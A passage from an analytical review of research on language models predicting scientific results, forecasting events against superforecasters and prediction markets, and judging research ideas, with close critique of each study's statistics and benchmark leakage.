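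P(methods) × P(result | methods) = P(result) × P(methods | result)

Both sides equal the probability of finding these methods and this result together, so a perfect predictor would give an abstract the same probability whether it read the text forwards or backwards. BrainBench measures how well a result fits the rest of the abstract, and a model can learn that from text in either order.

The items that were hard for models also differed from those that were hard for experts. Item difficulty had an average correlation of 0.69 between GPT-2 models. Between models and human experts, the correlation was only 0.13 for models trained on normal text and 0.05 for those trained on reversed text. The models therefore probably use different cues from the experts.

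These findings suggest that the skill comes from statistical regularities in the literature rather than humanlike understanding. It can still be a real skill, since the formulas that beat clinicians in Kahneman and Klein's review also only applied regularities consistently. But such a model should be less reliable when a new study differs from earlier ones, which is often when scientists most need a prediction.

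### Choosing between machine-learning methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue that BrainBench is easy because its two texts differ only in the result. They instead gave models summaries of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which idea had worked better. Neither summary mentioned any results.

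The researchers took both ideas in a pair from the same conference paper, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Student annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers.

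After training on the older outcomes, and with a program that found and summarised relevant earlier papers, GPT-4.1 got 77 per cent of the test pairs right. With the same program but without the training, it scored about 52 per cent, and reasoning models such as o3 did little better.

Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing the untrained models as no better than guessing. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, swapping their order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would get both answers right for a quarter of the pairs. A score of 52 per cent could come from a model that contradicted itself on 30 per cent of pairs and was right on 74 per cent of the rest. Training may therefore have improved the model's consistency as well as its judgement.

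People and the system were compared on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 per cent). The trained system was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). Choosing the best researcher for each topic after seeing the results would have raised the human score to 27. The researchers did surprisingly badly, but with so few pairs the system's true lead could be much smaller or larger than 15 points.

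GPT-4.1 learned to judge ideas only when it did not have to explain its reasoning. It scored 77 per cent when the researchers trained it just on which idea had won. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer, it scored 48 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the examples were poor because the untrained model was so weak at the task.

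The trained system might have learned shortcuts, such as preferring the newer or longer idea. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead it, but it slightly preferred longer ideas. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised methods, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system got 81.3 per cent of pairs right where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5 per cent where it did not. So it was not relying on any one of these shortcuts alone, though they may have influenced it. Part of the gap may be justified, since specialised methods may work better.

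The hardest test used 33 pairs that matched a new, unpublished idea with an existing method. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The system was right for 21 pairs (63.6 per cent), but random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. If the new ideas usually lost, always choosing the existing method would also have scored above half.

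*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the main finding with a larger collection of results from public leaderboards. After training on past outcomes, small models matched or beat leading models at predicting which idea would do better. In this field, feedback on outcomes seems to matter more than model size. The paper covers only language research, and its data may include errors from the leaderboards.

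### Predicting social-science results

Social-science experiments often measure how people respond to a message, so a model can simulate the participants. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They showed GPT-4 each message and had it answer as people of different backgrounds would. Their predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as for human forecasters.

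*Nature* published a revised version of the study in 2026, with similar conclusions. The economist Bickley, commenting on it, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects can still be high, because correlation ignores scale. If three messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A researcher could use those predictions to rank the messages, but not to judge whether the best one is worth using. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the human forecasts still contained information that the model's predictions lacked.

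Other studies provide evidence of both the skill and its limits. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of one large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecast of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, with worse performance on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

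GPT-4 is worse at predicting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, than at predicting main effects. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that it reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. It also often produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

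Training on past experiments helps here too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before this training, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's.

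The most recent test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments. It scored 3,068 predictions against results from 39 papers first shared in 2026, after the reported end of GPT-5.5's training data. The errors were small across many settings, which is encouraging, but a forecast of no effect would also have a small error wherever the true effect was small.

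### Leakage, altered wording and predictable results

A model that had been trained on the results could score highly without scientific intuition. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation in BrainBench by dividing each text's compressed size by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. A text with a high ratio has probably been memorised, because the model predicts it well even though ordinary compression software, which does not draw on the model's training data, cannot shrink it much. The Gettysburg Address had a high ratio, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Scientific papers known to be in some models' training data did not have high ratios either, so the method may miss texts that a model was trained on only once.

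Leakage may raise some scores, but it does not explain the models' skill at predicting results. The GPT-2 models are better evidence against it, because they were trained on papers published through 2022 and tested on abstracts from 2023, and the larger ones still beat the experts. In the social sciences, GPT-4's predictions also stayed highly correlated with the results of studies that had not been posted before its training ended.

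Clues in the altered wording are harder to rule out. An editor who changes a result may leave an awkward phrase, and a model could assign the edited version a lower probability without having learned any neuroscience. Luo and colleagues tested the models on the altered sentences alone, and accuracy fell sharply. An awkward phrase should still be awkward on its own, so the drop is good evidence that the models used the rest of the abstract.

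However, the models may have used the rest of the abstract to notice when an altered result fitted slightly less well with the aim or the conclusion. The instructions given to GPT-4 for altering the abstracts list contradicting the conclusion among its common mistakes, so this was a risk, although people checked every item. The human experts could have used the same clues and still did much worse, but models may be more sensitive to them. The studies of machine learning and social science avoid the problem because they use no altered texts.

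The third alternative is that published results are easy to predict. Journals favour clear, positive findings that fit earlier work, so a model could score well by learning what usually gets published. GPT-4 tends to predict effects that are too large, or that the original study did not find, which would be expected of a model that had learned from such a literature. This tendency could also arise because simulated people vary less than real ones. However, the plans for the 70 survey experiments were registered in advance, which limits selective reporting, and GPT-4 still ranked the effects well.

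Forecasters can also be tested on whether they know which results are predictable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts got about 20 per cent. These scores are not comparable with BrainBench's because many of the questions required a number or an explanation instead of a choice between two versions.

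The experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the results they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but knowledge the models chose themselves often lowered it. The models were poor at recognising which earlier findings mattered, which is a large part of what scientists mean by intuition.

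The perplexity gap in BrainBench, by contrast, did distinguish more reliable predictions from less reliable ones. The two tests used different models and questions, but they also measured confidence differently, and a model's stated confidence can be less accurate than the estimate in its activations. The models in *SciPredict* may therefore have had some sense of which results were predictable, even though their ratings did not reflect it. Researchers could check this by training a probe on the models' activations to predict which answers were right.

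## Forecasting events

Forecasting is a kind of claim assessment in which people can eventually check a judgement against the outcome. For example, a forecaster in January can estimate how likely a company is to file for a stock-market listing by the end of March, and anyone can look up the answer in April. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, publish precisely worded questions and record how each one turns out. A contract on a prediction market pays a fixed sum, say $1, if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. Researchers use these questions to compare language models with people and to train the models.

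### Scoring a forecast

Most studies use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows three forecasts of an event whose true probability is 80 per cent.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
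|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Saying 100 per cent instead of 80 improves the score by 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.36 if it does not. The overconfident forecaster therefore does worse on average, despite scoring better four times out of five. In general, if the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

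The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The first term depends on the question. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and 0.0475 for an event with a 5 per cent chance. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore not comparable.

Predicting rare events correctly also does little to improve the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who gets every rare event right but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is better.

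### How models compare with people

Early studies compared language models' forecasts with the combined forecasts of crowds of people. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for information, generated forecasts and combined them. On average, it was nearly as accurate as the crowd on competitive forecasting sites. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Park, Tetlock and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models and reports no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people in a tournament, though a comparison on only 31 questions could easily have missed one.

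*ForecastBench* (2024) set a higher standard by including superforecasters, people who have consistently outperformed even the combined forecasts of crowds. It used only questions whose answers were not yet known, and the superforecasters beat the models. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "superforecaster level" in such studies usually means the combined forecast of several experts. On the original ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better, the median forecast of about eight superforecasters scored 0.111, the best model at the time scored 0.133, and the median forecast of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145.

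By July 2026, language models had apparently caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices, where a machine has an obvious advantage.

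A non-significant difference does not prove equality. A larger weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a frozen human baseline. The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but many top forecasters now use AI for research, so the new baseline may not be purely human.

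Metaculus compares models with people who answer the same questions at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results*, covering early 2026, compared a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The bots' average score relative to the Pros was −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. However, nine of the ten Pros earned more points than any single bot.

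In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

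The people in the Cup had chosen to enter and were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewarded entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours a system that can answer every question and keep updating its forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, shows how much participation matters. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3 per cent. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. Participation cannot fully explain Liang's win, because his system also had to beat the people who answered most of the questions.

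### Learning from questions that have been answered

Kahneman and Klein held that skilled intuition needs rapid, unequivocal feedback. The outcome of an event is usually unequivocal, but a person who makes a forecast in January about June waits five months for one result. A model can make forecasts on an archive of already resolved questions and learn each outcome almost at once.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-weight model in this way. For each of 10,000 Polymarket questions, they picked a random date while the question was open and collected news headlines from before that date. The model read the question and headlines, reasoned about them and stated a probability p. Its reward was −(p − o)², the negative of its Brier score, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training made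 reasoning that earned higher rewards more likely. A later version also used about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

The researchers took precautions against leakage, the use of information from after the forecast date. The model saw each training question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had been settled. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3 to find headlines that gave away later information, and dropped the affected questions.

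On 1,265 test questions, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.215 before training and 0.199 after training on 10,000 questions. Using a larger training set and averaging seven forecasts per question improved the score to 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training and averaging together closed about 39 per cent of the model's original gap to the market.

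The way training scales rewards can push a model towards extreme forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance and the model tries forecasts of 90 and 100 per cent. The bolder forecast scores 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it does not, so it scores 0.03 less on average. But a standard training method, GRPO, divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which makes the small gain and the large loss count equally. Training then favours the bolder forecast, because it scores better four times out of five. A model that Turtel and colleagues trained this way put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100. Without the division, the share was 7.9 per cent.

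*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this model never learned to look for information, because the researchers chose its headlines. The improvement must therefore have come from how the model turned evidence into a probability, which makes the result more relevant to tacit skill. The model might have learned which evidence matters, or only how confident its forecasts should be. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a comparison between this kind of training and a simple correction applied afterwards, using the same model, data and computing power. That would help to tell the two explanations apart.

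A betting simulation gives some evidence that the model learned more than how confident to be. On questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 per cent, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. However, if the market tended to overprice "yes" on such questions, always betting on "no" would also have made money.

Newer projects also train models to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model looks for its own evidence before forecasting and earns a reward of 1 − (p − o)², where p is the probability it gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This could teach the model where to look, although a single score for a long chain of searches doesn't identify which step went wrong.

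### What each part of a forecasting system contributes

A modern forecasting system combines search, several runs of a model and a statistical correction, so a good score may have little to do with the model's own judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that keeps these parts separate. Several copies of a model research a question independently, basing each search on the results of the last, and each produces a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements between the copies and searches for facts that might resolve them. A formula then adjusts the final probability. The system scored 0.108 on the original ForecastBench questions, statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.111.

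Alur and colleagues switched search and market prices on and off for the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets.

| Information given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, no market price | 0.116 |
| Market price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and market price | 0.075 |

Copying the market price would have scored 0.096, so without search, the model's adjustments to the price made its forecasts less accurate. Search improved accuracy more than seeing the price did. The superforecasters scored 0.074 on these questions, so the system matched them only when it could see the price.

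In a broader test without the supervisor or the final correction, the score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with three searches planned in advance and 0.114 when the model could choose follow-up searches. Choosing what to look up next, which is part of a good researcher's skill, made only a small difference here. Metaculus found no clear difference between eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools, although a few hundred questions may be too few to show such small effects.

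Repeated runs help because a single run may miss an important article or start from a poor base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). Alur and colleagues found that asking a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final probability worked substantially worse than taking a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The model did better when asked to check disputed facts. In the Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against professional forecasters and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but adding many weaker bots made the result worse.

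The statistical correction counteracts hedging. Alur and colleagues report that models often forecast about 60 per cent when the evidence supports 85, and suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. The correction raises the odds to a power greater than 1, which moves every forecast away from 50 per cent. A power of 2 changes the odds of a 60 per cent forecast from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the forecast to 69 per cent. Turtel and colleagues had the opposite problem when training with GRPO, so a model's forecasts depend on its training as well as on the information it has.

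Without these aids, the model has only its own judgement. Its score of 0.123 without search is better than the public's median on ForecastBench (0.145 to 0.151, depending on the version) but worse than the superforecasters' (0.111 to 0.115). Pretraining therefore seems to give a model a useful sense of how events tend to go, though many of these questions are about data series, where knowing the base rate is often enough.

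A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that models still lack the tacit knowledge people gain from living, but that forecasting needs less of it than he had thought. People often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, but Preseen's system can do the analysis. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents. If he is right, forecasting systems make up for missing tacit knowledge with analysis, much as the persuasive models made up for a limited understanding of their listeners by supplying more facts. The large effect of search on the market questions supports his view, although Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that judgement can improve too.

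### Leakage and other problems with the tests

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often run a *backtest*, in which they give a model only information from before some past date and ask it about events that have since happened. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information can still reach the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not yet be known. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of Halawi and colleagues' questions had this flaw. The remedy is to include only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer. Turtel and colleagues did this by keeping only questions that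 had been scheduled to close by then.

Search engines also leak later information, because websites update old pages without changing the date and the engines rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. Filters can remove pages that state the outcome, but they can't easily correct the ranking. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 per cent of their search results leaked such information. If leaks were spread at random, a forecast based on 20 results would have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one.

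A model's training data may also cover events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, but it gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi when a prompt stated that its cutoff was later. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have guessed. They recommend using a model's release date instead of its stated cutoff, as *Do Your Own Research* does.

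Live questions prevent all these leaks, but a system can still copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. By that standard, the 2026 results are less impressive. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecaster median and Cassi AI's system, reliably beat the market price they had been given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The models do seem to have some independent information. On 1,610 harder questions from 322 prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored worse than the market (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better), but a combination of the two beat the market.

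Rankings can also reward gambling. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the American election in 2024. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had about an even chance of an excellent score, while an honest forecaster would have hedged and probably finished below the gamblers who guessed right. Testing forecasters over several separate periods would expose this. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, but the biggest winners among many traders are likely to have been lucky as well as skilled.

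Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that these flaws raised any published score, and they found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other tests. Their objections count most against claims based on backtests, including the parity with superforecasters that Alur and colleagues report, and less against the Metaculus results, where the outcomes were still unknown and the Pros' forecasts were hidden.

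### From months to decades

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Assuming that little will change is usually a good strategy over such periods, so Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo.

Success on short-term questions is a poor guide to success on long-term ones because very different beliefs can lead to nearly the same short-term forecast. Suppose one forecaster thinks a political system has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each month, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. Their forecasts of a collapse within three months are 3 and 0.3 per cent. If the first forecaster is right, the second will score only about 0.0007 worse on average, too little to affect most rankings.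 Over 30 years, the same beliefs imply probabilities of 97 and 30 per cent. The monthly chance is also unlikely to stay constant for that long, and a record of short-term forecasts is weak evidence of how well someone foresees such changes.

Long-range questions also provide almost no feedback. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. They did about equally well overall, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

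AI systems answer long-range questions as readily as short-range ones. In Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a system from the company FutureSearch takes five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. It gives sensible reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds, but it may be 14 years before anyone can score the forecast.

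Many long-range questions are also conditional, because people want to know what will happen if a government adopts a policy. If the government never adopts it, the forecast has no outcome to score. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions.

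## Judging which research is worth doing

Research taste is judgement about which questions and methods are worth pursuing. It involves predicting whether a project's result will matter if somebody spends a year on it. Scientists drop many ideas without trying them, so they seldom find out whether they were right to drop them. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, research taste should be hard to acquire, because the feedback is slow and often never comes. To test models for it, experimenters have had to replace the missing outcomes with something they can measure, such as experienced researchers' opinions, citation counts, or the projects a field later chooses.

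### Agreeing with experienced researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which also hosted the study. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in answer to those questions. After several rounds of selection, mostly by the model, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

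Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two people in the other pair, so that partners persuading each other would not raise the figure. The table shows how often the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better.

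| Judgements included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% (18 comparisons) |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion increased agreement only where a researcher came out of it strongly confident. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, because two people can agree and both be wrong. Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases they had different expectations about what would work, in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal.

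For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could come from different questions, but no proposal could appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so to estimate human performance they drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the first one's discussion and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the first researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time.

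The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent. The others scored between 41 and 59 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of guessers would therefore score within 1.96 × 5.2 points of 50, which is between 39.8 and 60.2 per cent. Fable 5 was at the edge of this range and every other model was inside it. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one got 55 or more pairs right, as Fable 5 did. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that any of the models has research taste. Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 per cent when it scored proposals one at a time, which is more encouraging.

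The human figure is also uncertain. It could have been anywhere from 70 to 82 per cent, depending on which surplus pairs the researchers dropped to limit each proposal to ten pairs. Four proposals still appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, the human estimate is about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent, which narrows the gap from 17 points to about 8. Two of the ten researchers also supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs, so the test measures agreement with the firm opinions of very few people.

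### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Both they and the human researchers had instructions to ignore this, because every proposal answered its question adequately. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed.

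Fable 5 got about 51 of the 74 pairs from different questions right (69 per cent) and about 55 right in total, so it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same question right. Guessing would produce a score that low less than 2 per cent of the time, so Fable 5 was probably applying a consistent standard that the researchers did not share. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. The low score looks more like the result of a habit of following instructions than a lack of taste.

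Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, which is how apprentices learn, had mixed results. It raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59 to 66 per cent but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51 to 41. The models' explanations suggest this was because many had drawn crude rules from the examples, such as checking whether a particular researcher had liked a technique before.

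The test may also be unusually hard for models. Before the researchers started, Opus 4.6 had chosen the proposals from a much larger set, probably removing those with weaknesses that a model could easily see. The remaining differences would be ones that models tend to miss.

### One researcher's taste

If experienced researchers disagree so often, there may be several tastes to learn and no single right answer. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, separate what researchers can agree on from what they cannot. Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. Everyone shares these scores. It then estimates how much weight one person gives to each criterion:

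preference for A over B = sum of [weight × (A's score − B's score)] + adjustments

A positive total means the person should prefer A. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B for novelty and 2 points lower for generality. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.7 and generality at 0.3 gets a total of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 and chooses A. With the weights reversed, the total is −0.8 and the researcher chooses B. The adjustments are conditional rules for preferences that fixed weights can't express.

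Fifteen comparisons are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts from weights that fit researchers in general. To improve this starting point, Fan and colleagues give a "teacher" model the outcomes of older projects. The teacher rewrites the scoring guide and the general rules, but a check rejects any revision that relies on facts unavailable when the proposal was written. The system that judges new proposals has no access to the outcomes.

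Seven researchers in quantum algorithms then made 15 comparisons each. The system learned that their tastes differed sharply, and in some cases it correctly predicted that two researchers would make opposite choices about the same pair. In an interactive trial, users were more likely to inspect or pursue the proposals it ranked highly for them. This shows that the system identified projects people like, though they may like projects that would fail.

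In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected more data from each person. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings, then tested how often each reward model picked the idea that a given PhD researcher had rated higher.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Researcher 1's preferences | Researcher 2's preferences |
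|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

Training on a researcher's own ratings improved the prediction by only 2 to 5 points over training on the other researcher's. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both researchers, and the language models' ratings reflected much less of it. The language models may have captured less partly because they scored ideas on set criteria such as feasibility, while the researchers gave one overall rating. Two people are too few to show how much taste researchers generally share, but the result suggests that some taste is shared and that models can learn it from ratings.

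Gu and colleagues next trained small models to produce ideas that each reward model scored highly. The two researchers preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Someone choosing at random would reach 19 or more about one time in ten, so it is uncertain whether the ideas themselves improved.

### Learning from citations

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, but citations already provide a rough measure of how the scientific community values each paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model to judge research ideas, then used it to train a second model to propose them.

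1. They collected 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and matched them in pairs from the same field and year, where one paper had significantly more citations than the other. This gave about 720,000 pairs. Without matching, a judge could succeed by picking the older paper or the one from the larger field.
2. The judge read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one. Training gave it a reward of 1 for choosing the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise.
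3. The second model read an existing paper and proposed several ideas for following it up. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or 0.71.

Comparing ideas this way means the judge does not have to give an absolute score, which would be hard to define for something as open-ended as a research idea.

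The training worked well by its own measure. The score of a judge with 30 billion weights rose from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.6 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more general model. On papers from 2025, which is after the training period, the judge's score rose from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. Tong and colleagues report that the skill carried over to fields not included in the training and to measures of reception other than citations.

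Inconsistent answers counted as wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' test of research ideas, so a guesser would score about 25 per cent. The smallest model scored 5.3 per cent before training and 61.9 per cent afterwards. Its first score was so far below 25 per cent that it must have been choosing mostly by position, and much of its gain came from learning to be consistent. The larger models started well above 25 per cent, so their gains are better evidence of improved judgement.

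These scores are much higher than those in TASTE, but the task is also easier. An abstract usually reports what the project found, whereas a proposal can only describe what the researchers hope to find. Tong and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar numbers of citations. The higher scores therefore don't show that training on citations would help a model choose between proposals.

### Quality or popularity

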